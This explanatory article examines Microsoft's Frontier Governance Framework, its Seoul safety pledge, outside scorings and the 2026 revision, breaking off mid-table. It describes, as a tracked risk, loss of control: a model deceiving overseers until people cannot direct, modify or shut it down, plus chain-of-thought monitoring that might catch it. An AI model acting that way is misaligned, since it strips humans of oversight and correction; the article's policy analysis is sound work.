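# Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and its Seoul safety pledge

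## The Seoul pledge and the first framework, May 2024 to February 2025

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is a policy for finding and limiting dangerous abilities in the company's most capable AI models. Microsoft published it to keep a promise made nine months earlier at the AI Seoul Summit, where it and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. "Frontier" in both titles refers to the most advanced general-purpose models of the day. The policy covers models that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or mount a destructive cyberattack, and models that can do expert-level work on their own. Microsoft published a revised edition, *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a year later.

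### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. The commitments are voluntary. The text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), groups eight numbered promises under three outcomes.

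Five of the eight promises fall under the first outcome, which is that companies effectively identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. Under promise I, companies assess risks across a model's whole life, including before they deploy it and, where appropriate, before and during training. Under promise II, they decide in advance on thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. A company may define its thresholds by what a model can do, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. Companies also agreed to take advice on the thresholds from trusted actors, such as their home governments, to explain how they chose the thresholds, and to give specific examples of intolerable situations.

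Promise III is to explain how the company will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or by protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Under Promise IV, if a model reaches a threshold anyway, companies may continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Promise V is to keep investing in the ability to do all this.

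Under the second outcome, accountability, companies commit in promise VI to keep the first five promises and to assign people and resources to doing so. The third outcome, transparency, covers the last two promises. In promise VII, companies agree to report publicly on how they carry out the others, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. In promise VIII, they agree to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing their models, their safety frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks.

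To demonstrate this, each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, in France. Companies could change their approach later if they announced the change and gave their reasons. The text contains no penalty for a company that falls short. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it. The UK government published his statement with the announcement.

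In the same release, Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, called the commitments an important acknowledgement that safety frameworks must help address risks at the frontier of AI development. He wrote that the industry must keep adapting its policies "to keep pace with science and societal expectations". His statement did not mention thresholds or the promise to hold a model back.

### How Microsoft handled frontier models before the pledge

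When Microsoft signed the Seoul pledge, it already had a review process for frontier models, which it shared with OpenAI, the developer that supplied them. Microsoft (2023), written for the UK AI Safety Summit, described a joint Deployment Safety Board whose processes dated from 2021. The two companies had together defined capability thresholds, though Microsoft did not describe where they were set. A model that reached one had to pass a review before its first release or its later deployment in products. Teams from both companies documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, and the companies also used the review to investigate what the model could do. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, went through this process. Microsoft then separately reviewed the model inside a finished product, where engineers could add further safeguards and measure their effect.

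According to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, Microsoft once tested GPT-4 in India through its search engine Bing without this board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. A Microsoft spokesperson first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. The episode is relevant to any voluntary review because only the two companies that had set up the board could enforce its role.

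For generative AI in general, Microsoft relied on an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), published in the same month as the Seoul summit, explained that product teams must identify, measure and manage risks before release, and that a specialist group, the AI Red Team, attacks high-risk products to expose their failures. Microsoft was also arranging for outsiders to test highly capable models for abilities related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Seoul pledge went beyond these arrangements mainly by obliging Microsoft to state publicly how much risk it would tolerate.

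### The date of publication

The 2025 version is dated only "February 2025". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and keeps an index of company safety policies, dates the framework to 8 February 2025 in a copy of that index stored in March 2026 under Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. This is a single entry in a secondary source, but nothing contradicts it. In Microsoft's *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit* (2025), an article written the week after the summit, Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, referred to the framework as an existing document.

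Microsoft met the deadline with its framework on 8 February 2025. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* gives 10 and 11 February as the dates of the summit at the Grand Palais in Paris, and The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracked the pledges, took 10 February as the deadline. *Navigating New Frontiers* (Murugesan, 2025) describes a wider programme of events that began on 6 February, with two days of science followed by a weekend of culture. Microsoft was two days late only if the summit is taken to have begun with that programme.

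Governments paid little attention to the deadline once it arrived. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), a commentary from the British defence and security think tank, notes that the organisers in Paris left out any follow-up with the companies that had promised frameworks. METR tracked the frameworks in its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and in a later, undated edition four of the original sixteen signatories still had none: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

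### Three tracked capabilities and a first screen

The framework revolves around what Microsoft calls tracked capabilities, meaning abilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale and that might emerge in the short to medium term. The 2025 version has three:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the ability to give significant uplift to someone trying to develop and use such a weapon.
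- **Offensive cyberoperations:** the ability to give significant uplift to someone trying to carry out highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure.
- **Advanced autonomy:** the ability to complete expert-level tasks without supervision, including research on AI itself.

Uplift is the extra help a model gives someone beyond what existing tools and information offer. A chatbot gives a chemist no uplift by repeating a textbook chapter on toxins, but it may give a good deal by finding the error in the chemist's failed synthesis. The definition of autonomy does not depend on uplift, because it concerns what the model can do alone.

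Testing a model thoroughly for these abilities is slow and needs specialists, so Microsoft begins with a less demanding screen, the leading indicator assessment. It screens any model that its teams are optimising for frontier capabilities and any other model that it expects may have them. It also screens any model that takes more than 10^26 FLOPs to pre-train, whatever its expected capabilities. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and pre-training is the initial phase in which a model learns from a vast body of data. The total number of FLOPs used in training is a rough measure of a model's scale. Microsoft concedes that the link between computation and ability is imperfect. It committed to revisiting the threshold as training becomes more efficient and as developers find ways to improve models outside pre-training, such as letting them compute for longer before they answer.

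The screen does not look for weapons knowledge or hacking skill directly. It uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, to measure six general abilities that Microsoft regards as precursors of the dangerous ones:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- long-context reasoning, or working with very long documents
- spatial understanding and awareness
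- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

A benchmark must meet three conditions to enter the suite. The best existing models should typically score below 70% on it, because a test on which they already score 95% can't show a large improvement in a new model. It must measure an advanced general ability rather than a commercial application such as predicting financial markets. It must also have enough questions to average out the randomness in a model's answers.

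A model moves from screening to closer study if it shows "frontier capabilities", which Microsoft defines in a footnote. The model must either make a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities or exceed the frontier in most of them. Microsoft attaches no number to "significant" and does not specify whose models mark the frontier, though the term most naturally means the best models from any developer. A model that only equals the strongest competitor does not meet this definition, whereas the Seoul commitments define frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. The screen could also miss a specialised model, such as one trained heavily on virology that gains a dangerous skill without a leap in any of the six general abilities. Microsoft described general benchmarks as the most useful early warning available at the time, and it intended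 to move towards testing for the tracked capabilities directly as evaluation methods improved.

Microsoft runs the screen during pre-training, when pre-training ends, and before deployment. It then repeats the screen at least every six months, since further training and better tools can make a model more capable after release.

### The deeper assessment and the four ratings

The deeper capability assessment rates each tracked capability as low, medium, high or critical. Evaluators test the model with adversarial questioning and systematic measurement, then record their methods, their results and how much they trust them. Outside experts take part "as appropriate". The evaluators must also make a serious effort to elicit the most that the model can do. They may train it further on the task, refine the prompts, connect it to tools or have several copies work together. This effort should match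 the resources of the people Microsoft is worried about, so a model that a well-funded group might want to use should get more elicitation than one that could interest only amateurs.

Microsoft then combines the test results with a holistic risk assessment of factors outside the model. These include social and institutional barriers to harm, the safeguards Microsoft could build around the model, and the marginal uplift over what people can already get, including from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. There is a case for using that baseline, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally helpful one is freely available. But the baseline rises with every open-weight release, so a model that would have rated high one year could rate medium the next with no change in its abilities. Microsoft calls the outcome a "pre-mitigation" score, yet the holistic assessment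 already considers possible safeguards, and the 2025 version leaves unclear how much they can lower the score at this stage.

The ratings depend on capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of what a model at each level can do. Microsoft chose words over numbers because, in its view, the science of evaluation was too young for anything more rigid. For advanced autonomy the levels are these:

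| Rating | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Complete a small number of basic tasks, including software engineering tasks that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Complete more complex tasks by itself, including software engineering worth a few hours of human labour, but with a person needed to correct complex errors or deal with changes in the operating environment |
| High | Either complete a range of generalist tasks worth several days of human labour and correct complex errors appropriately, or complete by itself the vast majority of coding tasks at the level of expert humans |
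| Critical | Fully automate the process of AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour, greatly accelerating that research |

The weapons thresholds depend on who receives the help and how new the weapon is. A model rates low if it refuses or only repeats public information, and medium if it gives an expert some assistance with a known threat. It rates high if it meaningfully helps an expert with a novel threat, or helps someone with a general scientific education develop and deliver a known one. It rates critical if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it significantly lowers the barriers for a person with little skill. As worded, even extensive help to an expert with a known threat rates no higher than medium.

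For cyberattacks, a model is rated low if it can gather public information but cannot meaningfully plan or execute an attack. A medium-rated model automates parts of simple work, such as phishing, for a low-skilled person. A high-rated model meaningfully helps someone of low to medium skill mount highly disruptive attacks, for example by finding chains of flaws unknown to the software's makers. With a critical-rated model, a novice could find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or a well-resourced expert could break into hardened targets by new methods.

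### Safeguards, sign-off and the pause clause

A low or medium rating allows release under Microsoft's ordinary rules for responsible AI. A high or critical rating requires further review and two sets of measures, one to prevent theft of the model and the other to prevent its misuse.

Every model that enters the leading indicator assessment gets a baseline of security. A model rated high must be protected against insiders and most cybercrime groups. Microsoft restricts access to its weights, encrypts them, adds overlapping layers of defence and hires or assigns people to simulate a theft. For models rated critical, Microsoft promises its strongest security but admits that the practices need more work. These will likely include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

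The safety measures include training the model to refuse harmful requests, documenting its limits for customers, monitoring for abuse and releasing the model first to a small group of trusted users. Microsoft then evaluates the model again. If any rating is still high or critical, engineers must do more to reduce the risk. Under the pause clause, if Microsoft identifies a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it will pause development and deployment until mitigation practices catch up. Microsoft itself judges what counts as sufficient. The clause is its counterpart to the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy, and the company repeated it two months later in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

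The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to release a model. They receive its risk ratings from before and after mitigation and a recommendation, which must state that safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium, that its marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure and trustworthy deployment. The officers must also be satisfied that staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. Internal auditors and the board of directors oversee the process, and employees can report concerns anonymously. No outside body has to approve a release. Microsoft commits to publishing each model's risk classification and information about its evaluations, but it may withhold details that would be dangerous or commercially sensitive.

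### One model from first screen to release

To see how the stages connect, suppose Microsoft trains a hypothetical model called Larch for long programming projects, using 2 × 10^26 FLOPs in pre-training. That amount of compute alone brings Larch into the leading indicator assessment. Its scores are unremarkable midway through pre-training, but at the end it solves 71% of the problems on a software engineering benchmark where the previous best model solved 52%. Microsoft's staff judge this a significant jump in one of the six abilities, which is enough for a deeper assessment even though Larch is ordinary at the other five.

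The evaluators connect Larch to a code editor and a set of servers and let several copies divide the work. It finishes projects that would take a person three or four days, and when a server fails, it diagnoses the fault and continues. That meets the first description of a high rating for autonomy. Larch rates low on weapons and medium on cyberattacks, but one high rating is enough for Microsoft to tighten access to the weights and have a team try to steal them.

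Training a model to refuse requests works for questions about nerve agents, but Larch's autonomy rating is harder to lower because it comes from an ability to work unaided, which is what customers would pay for. The 2025 version contains no safeguard specific to autonomy. Engineers could cap the length of each session, require a person to approve important steps and monitor the model's written reasoning. Whether this would bring Larch down to medium depends on whether evaluators then rate the product with its restrictions or the bare model. The restricted product may well fit the description of a model that needs human intervention, but the bare model could still do several days' work alone. Microsoft's text supports rating the restricted product, since it counts safeguards at the system level, but it also refers to re-evaluating the model "to ensure capabilities are rated low or medium".

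Suppose the evaluators take the first reading and settle on medium. Their recommendation goes to the executive officers. If the officers approve it, Larch goes to a group of trusted customers before general release, and its next deeper assessment is due within six months. If the evaluators had kept the rating at high and the engineers had found nothing more to try, the pause clause would have required Microsoft to stop both the release and further work on Larch until someone devised a better safeguard.

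## How the first version measured up against the pledge and outside raters

Microsoft met the deadline, but the Seoul commitments also set out what a company's framework should contain. Judged on its wording alone, the 2025 version meets four of the eight promises and partly meets the other four.

| Seoul promise | Verdict | Deciding passage in the 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks across a model's life | Met | Microsoft screens models during pre-training, after it and before deployment, then at least every six months |
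| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk, with outside advice and reasons | Partly met | Appendix I describes four levels for each tracked capability, but Microsoft reports no advice from governments and does not explain why it drew the lines where it did |
| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risk within the thresholds | Partly met | Security rises with the rating, but the release rule for every high or critical rating is "Further review and mitigations required" |
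| IV. Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold, and hold it back if necessary | Met | "We will pause development and deployment" if Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk |
| V. Keep investing in the ability to do this | Met | Microsoft undertakes to contribute to research on safeguards and to discuss improvements to the framework every six months |
| VI. Assign people and resources | Partly met | Executive officers make the final decision, subject to internal audit and board oversight, but Microsoft mentions no staff or budget |
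| VII. Report publicly | Met | Microsoft will publish evaluations and risk classifications, apart from dangerous or commercially sensitive details |
| VIII. Explain what part outsiders play | Partly met | Outside experts join evaluations "as appropriate", but Microsoft names nobody outside the company who checks that it follows the framework |

The first version falls short of promise VI only on resources, which must be "sufficient" according to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the pledge, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Whether it meets promises II, III and VIII depends on how precise the pledge requires it to be.

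### Whether thresholds in words count

The Seoul text requires thresholds that someone can check, but they don't have to be numerical. Microsoft defended describing thresholds in words, saying this offers "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the understanding of frontier risk is still immature. It also argued that before countries can set meaningful risk thresholds, assessors need better ways to weigh factors outside the model, such as safeguards in the surrounding product and the strength of social institutions.

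This defence has some merit. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which records discussions linked to the Paris summit, notes that several participants found it hard to translate between risk thresholds and capability thresholds. For example, a company may be able to measure how well a model finds software flaws without knowing how many successful attacks would follow. A fixed score can also go out of date as models become too capable for the test it is based on.

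The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Microsoft belongs, says in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that thresholds indicate when a model's potential risks warrant deeper inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. Microsoft's high rating fits that description. The Seoul pledge concerns a stricter threshold, the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. Microsoft never labels a level intolerable, but its release rule implies one. A model must be rated low or medium before release, so a risk is intolerable if it is still rated high or critical after engineers have applied the safeguards.

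Some levels are much easier to test for than others. The autonomy levels refer to hours or days of human work, which evaluators can time, but the weapons levels use phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Suppose science graduates complete 30% of the steps in a harmless laboratory exercise by themselves and 45% with a model's help. If evaluators extrapolate from this to a known weapon and consider the gain meaningful, they rate the model high and it needs more safeguards. The 2025 version contains no rule for deciding whether a gain is meaningful, so two careful evaluators could give the same result different ratings.

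Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) disputed Microsoft's case in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI. They argued that a quantitative threshold need not be inflexible, and that a cautious estimate may be less arbitrary than a qualitative phrase until better indicators exist. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is a partial precedent, since it includes achieving a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Microsoft's critical level for autonomy describes a model "majorly accelerating" AI research but gives no figure. Microsoft had also promised to discuss the framework every six months, so it would have had regular chances to correct a bad number.

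Microsoft's descriptions therefore count as thresholds under the pledge, but those for weapons and cyberattacks are too vague for an outsider to apply reliably. Even with more precise wording, promise II would be "partly met", because Microsoft doesn't explain why it set the thresholds where it did.

### What a high or critical rating commits Microsoft to

In the appendix, Microsoft sets a deployment requirement for each level. For both high and critical, the requirement on all three tracked capabilities is "further review and mitigations required", which, read alone, commits Microsoft to very little. A model that could help a novice build a known biological weapon has the same requirement as one that codes like an expert.

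The main text adds the second evaluation and the pause clause. A reader can therefore predict that no model still rated high should reach customers, but not how Microsoft will ensure this. Microsoft lists safeguards only as examples and does not assign any of them to a particular level or capability. Stelling and colleagues pointed out that a model rated high for cyberattacks may need different safeguards from one rated critical for automated AI research. They gave Microsoft 25% for how precisely it defined its safeguards.

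The outside raters gave the framework only 10% for defining the standard that the safeguards must reach. OpenAI earned 75% on that criterion by setting three targets: resistance to users who try to get around the safeguards, monitoring that detects harmful activity, and access limited to vetted users. Such targets leave engineers free to choose their methods, so Microsoft could have been more specific without guessing which techniques would work on future models.

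The pause clause scored 25%. Stelling and colleagues called it a clear commitment but wanted Microsoft to tie it to defined safeguard thresholds, so that the decision to pause would be unambiguous, and to develop a procedure for pausing. These are fair criticisms of the clause as a safety measure. But the pledge lets the company judge the remaining risk, so the clause satisfies promise IV despite its low score.

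### The part of outsiders and governments

Microsoft gives outsiders several roles but decides when their involvement is appropriate, so none of these roles is guaranteed for any particular model. It consulted unnamed internal and external experts on which capabilities to track. Outside specialists who meet its security standards may take part in evaluations, and third parties may help simulate the theft of a model's weights.

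Governments have a smaller role. The pledge called for their input on thresholds "as appropriate", in the UK government's words, and Microsoft does not report any from the United States or elsewhere. Microsoft promises to expand its collaboration with governments on AI risk in general, but it does not promise to notify a government when a model reaches a critical rating. Anthropic committed to telling a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the second tier of Anthropic's safety policy.

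Companies could disclose much more before a model is finished. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), a paper on how two of the Seoul promises fit together, lists details such as the location and ownership of the computing clusters, the security measures, the outside bodies hired to test the model, and the number of weeks those testers will have. Microsoft does not commit to sharing these details with anyone during training. The list goes beyond the pledge, but the length of testing is useful to know because an outside evaluation that lasts three days may find much less than one that lasts two months.

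Promise VIII is easy to keep, because a company can meet it by saying that outsiders have no role. Microsoft addresses outsiders' role in evaluating models, but it does not explain whether anyone outside the company judges the framework's adequacy or Microsoft's adherence to it. The "independent" audit that Microsoft mentions is internal.

### METR's inventory

METR has compared the published frameworks without grading them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) already counted Microsoft among twelve companies with a policy in its March edition. The METR edition of December 2025 looks for nine shared elements and finds all nine in Microsoft's text:

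- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- safeguards on deployment
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- efforts to elicit a model's full capabilities
- a schedule for evaluations
- accountability
- a process for updating the policy

Microsoft's framework contains every element on METR's list. Only five other companies have policies that do: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. The rarest element is full capability elicitation, which METR finds in seven policies, followed by conditions for halting development, in eight.

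METR's inventory shows that Microsoft addressed all the usual subjects, but it does not measure how firm the commitments are. All twelve policies contain the accountability element, for instance, yet Stelling and colleagues scored the same companies from 7% to 49% on governance.

METR also lists the dangers each policy covers. Microsoft's three are close to the three most common, which are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google DeepMind also included harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Magic, a coding-model developer, also included models that copy themselves and operate independently. Microsoft had no separate category for any of these in 2025, but it added loss of control and harmful manipulation in the 2026 version.

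### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues produced the most detailed assessment of Microsoft's text. They took practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, turned them into 65 weighted criteria and applied these to the same twelve frameworks. Each criterion receives between 0%, for a subject that the company does not mention, and 100%, for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments earn more than phrases such as "may consider". The criteria fall under four dimensions of equal weight:

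- **Risk identification:** how a company finds dangers and works out how they could cause harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it accepts, and how it would know that a model had exceeded that level.
- **Risk treatment:** its safeguards and how it monitors them.
- **Risk governance:** who decides, who challenges the decision and who checks.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Microsoft scored 18%, which was the median, and tied with Amazon for sixth place.

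| Dimension | Microsoft | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 13% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 28% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 24% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

An appendix to the study lists higher scores for Microsoft than the main results do, at 19% overall and 27% for governance. Most of the difference comes from one criterion, internal audit, where Microsoft's score is 75% in the appendix table but 50% in the written reasons for the scores. The main results match the written reasons.

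The scores apply to the 2025 version. The quotations come from that text, and the raters criticised Microsoft for omitting manipulation and loss of control, which the 2026 version includes. The raters revised their study after February 2026, since it refers to a policy Anthropic released that month, but they did not rescore Microsoft.

Microsoft scored 7% for risk identification, tied with Cohere and the South Korean company Naver for the lowest score among the twelve companies. It scored zero for explaining why it left out certain risks and for searching for unknown ones before release, though no company scored more than 10% for such a search. Microsoft also scored zero for publishing risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a capability could lead to harm. Meta, by contrast, published threat scenarios, such as an AI system breaking into a well-protected corporate network from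 start to finish, and xAI set out five steps by which a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Microsoft's best result in this dimension was 50%, for prioritizing risks by severity and likelihood.

On risk analysis, Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state the most harm it would accept and how likely that harm could be. Microsoft scored zero on putting numbers to either, but no company scored above 10%. The researchers also objected that Microsoft measures uplift against a baseline set partly by other companies' releases.

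Microsoft did better on treatment, where it came third. It earned 75% each for matching its elicitation efforts to the resources of likely attackers and for repeating its evaluations every six months. It received 49% for measures against model theft, second only to Amazon's 74%. It scored zero on outside vetting of its evaluation methods.

Microsoft's highest mark on any criterion was 90%, for describing its governance structure publicly, and no other company matched it. It received 75% each for naming the executives responsible for decisions, for its rules on approving a release, and for letting employees report concerns anonymously with protection from retaliation. The raters found no management committee for risk, no central risk team and no procedure for escalating an incident, and gave zero for each.

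Microsoft earned its better marks mostly for things a large, established company already has, such as security practices, sign-off rules and reporting channels. It scored worst on analysing the dangers themselves. Stelling and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the whole industry, suggesting that companies can borrow governance practices from banking or aviation, but mature methods for analysing frontier AI risk may not yet exist. That excuses some of Microsoft's low marks, but not its failure to explain why it excluded particular risks, which would have taken only a paragraph.

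### How much weight the scores can bear

Microsoft's 18% score measures its framework against criteria that Stelling and colleagues describe as an aspirational benchmark, so it is not the share of the pledge that Microsoft kept. Some of the criteria go beyond the Seoul text, which does not ask for a chief risk officer, a probability for each kind of harm or an outside audit. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would score only 51%. That is a fairer yardstick than 100%, since it is based entirely on commitments that companies have already published. Microsoft's score is about a third of it.

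The raters also read only the companies' frameworks, so they graded documents rather than conduct. A company with careful internal practices may score too low if its policy is thin, and one with a detailed policy may score too high if it ignores that policy. Microsoft may be an example of the first. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes a taxonomy of risks that the company regularly develops and applies across its technology, but the raters gave no credit for material of this kind. The criteria also test whether a process is present, not whether it works, so a company can score well for a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

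The raters also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Four researchers scored or reviewed the results, and they published their reasons so that readers could disagree. Readers have grounds to disagree with parts of Microsoft's assessment. The raters gave it 10% for board oversight, inferring that its general corporate governance would probably involve the board, but the sentence they quoted in support stops just before the words "and board oversight". The omission is unlikely to change the total much, because Microsoft still describes no board committee for risk. They also faulted Microsoft for having no risk modelling, yet elsewhere described its capability thresholds as grounded in it. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

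Rankings depend on what the raters count. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta, at 21%, just ahead of Google DeepMind, at 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers what companies do beyond their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A gap of a few points between Microsoft and its neighbours in SaferAI's table therefore means little. The difference between Microsoft's scores for identifying risks (7%) and treating them (28%) is harder to dismiss.

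A broader index of company conduct would be a useful check on these document scores, but one of the best known leaves Microsoft out. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, grades seven companies in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek. The criteria include current harms, information sharing and governance. Anthropic came first with a C+, and Zhipu and DeepSeek both failed. Microsoft was one of the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments, which DeepSeek never signed.

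## The February 2026 revision and what it changed

Microsoft revised its framework after a year, mainly because of new laws. In the change log, Microsoft describes the 2026 version as an update following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

Microsoft left much of the text unchanged, including the pause clause and the thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, so "meaningful uplift" still has no definition. The changes it did make are mixed.

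| Subject | 2025 version | 2026 version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | Three | Five, but the two new ones have no thresholds | Slightly stronger |
| Search for new risks | "Ongoing assessment" | Open-ended red teaming, horizon scanning, literature reviews and incident monitoring | Stronger |
| Risk modelling | A passing reference to threat models | A described method for every tracked capability | Stronger |
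| Screening points | During and after pre-training, and before deployment | Also after post-training | Stronger |
| Outside evaluators | Take part "as appropriate" | Staff independent of the model's developers decide whether to involve them | Slightly stronger |
| Serious incidents | Reporting channels and remedies | Also investigations, reports to regulators as appropriate, and later reviews | Stronger |
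| Publication of revisions | On adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days for all material revisions | Stronger |
| Repeat deeper assessments | At least every six months | After material changes to a model's risk profile | Weaker |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months | Weaker |
| Meaning of "frontier capabilities" | Defined in a footnote | No definition | Weaker |
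| Automated chain-of-thought monitoring | Given as an example | No mention | Weaker |
| Risk factors outside the model | Inform the rating | "May" inform the rating | Neutral, since they can raise or lower it |
| General AI standards | No mention | References to ISO and NIST standards | Neutral, since Microsoft sets no new test |
| Models in scope | Microsoft's own triggers | Legal triggers and a fine-tuning rule | Mixed |

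### Two new capabilities without thresholds

Loss of control means a model's ability to undermine human control, for instance by deception, until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. Harmful manipulation is the ability to distort people's beliefs or behaviour strategically and at scale. Both additions match the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU AI Act. The Code requires signatories to assess four risks, and Microsoft already tracked the other two, weapons and cyberattacks.

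Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says the company updated the framework "to address loss of control risks". Microsoft has committed to tracking both additions but has not written thresholds for either. It is still researching how to test for them before deployment and how much risk to accept. Evaluators are supposed to rate every tracked capability against the thresholds in the appendix. If they caught a model deceiving its overseers, they would have no description of a high or critical level to compare it with, and therefore no rating to trigger tighter security. The pause clause could still apply, since it does not depend on a rating.

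### Better descriptions of testing

The revision adds a passage on how Microsoft uses risk modelling to choose what to test. For each tracked capability, staff select scenarios and likely attackers, then look for technical bottlenecks, the difficult steps an attacker would have to get past. If a model clearly cannot help with a necessary step, evaluators can rule out that scenario early and concentrate on the others. Stelling and colleagues had given the 2025 version no credit for published risk models. Microsoft now describes its method but still does not publish the risk models.

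The extra screen comes after post-training, when developers refine a pre-trained model. They often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers and can greatly improve its reasoning and coding. Under the 2025 version, Microsoft might not have noticed such a gain until the last check before deployment.

Outside evaluators may now test a model directly or review Microsoft's own tests. The model's developers no longer decide whether to involve them, which is useful because developers have the most interest in a quick release, but the decision stays within the company. Microsoft's transparency report describes work over the previous year with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks, such as biological and cyber weapons. It also mentions agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The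 framework names neither institute, so Microsoft could end these arrangements without violating it.

### What Microsoft took out

The most serious loss is the deeper assessment every six months. Microsoft now repeats it only if a released model's risk profile changes materially, for example because customers become able to fine-tune the model. There is a case for this, since repeating expensive tests on an unchanged model may reveal little, and a material change could prompt a new assessment in less than six months.

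But a model can become more dangerous without any change by Microsoft. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical coding model, has been on sale for eight months when outside programmers release a tool that lets it work unsupervised for a week. Microsoft still runs the leading indicator assessment every six months, and that assessment takes new tools into account. However, a model goes on to deeper assessment only if it shows frontier capabilities, and by then newer models may have overtaken Larch. Larch could therefore avoid deeper assessment even though its abilities had grown. Microsoft could treat the tool as a material change, but both of its examples of such changes concern fine-tuning. The old rule would have required a new rating either way.

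Microsoft also deleted the footnote that defined frontier capabilities, though the phrase still determines which models go on to deeper assessment. The old definition was loose, but an outsider could have used it to argue from a model's scores that the model needed deeper assessment.

Chain-of-thought monitoring means checking the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The 2025 version mentioned automated monitoring of this kind only as an example, to be used "as appropriate", so Microsoft gave up little by removing it. The timing is odd, though, because Microsoft had just added loss of control to its list, and evaluators might find signs of deception in a model's written reasoning.

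Microsoft gave only some of the reasons that the Seoul commitments require for such changes. It cited regulatory obligations for the yearly review, although New York's law requires a review at least once a year and would have allowed the six-monthly one. For the change to deeper assessments, it cited "emerging industry standards" without naming any. The change log has no specific entry for the deleted definition or the monitoring example.

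Microsoft wrote in the transparency report that the revisions "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". This seems to conflict with the change log, which lists an adjusted timetable for deeper assessments. Both could be true if no model had yet been due for a repeat assessment, or if Microsoft still follows the old timetable without promising to.

### From company triggers to legal ones

In 2025 Microsoft used its own criteria to decide which models to screen, either expected capabilities or pre-training compute above 10^26 FLOPs. Under the 2026 version, it instead screens models that fall under the frontier requirements of applicable laws and models that it substantially fine-tunes.

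It names three laws as examples:

| Law | Training compute threshold | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOPs | 2 August 2025, for general-purpose models |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | More than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2026 |
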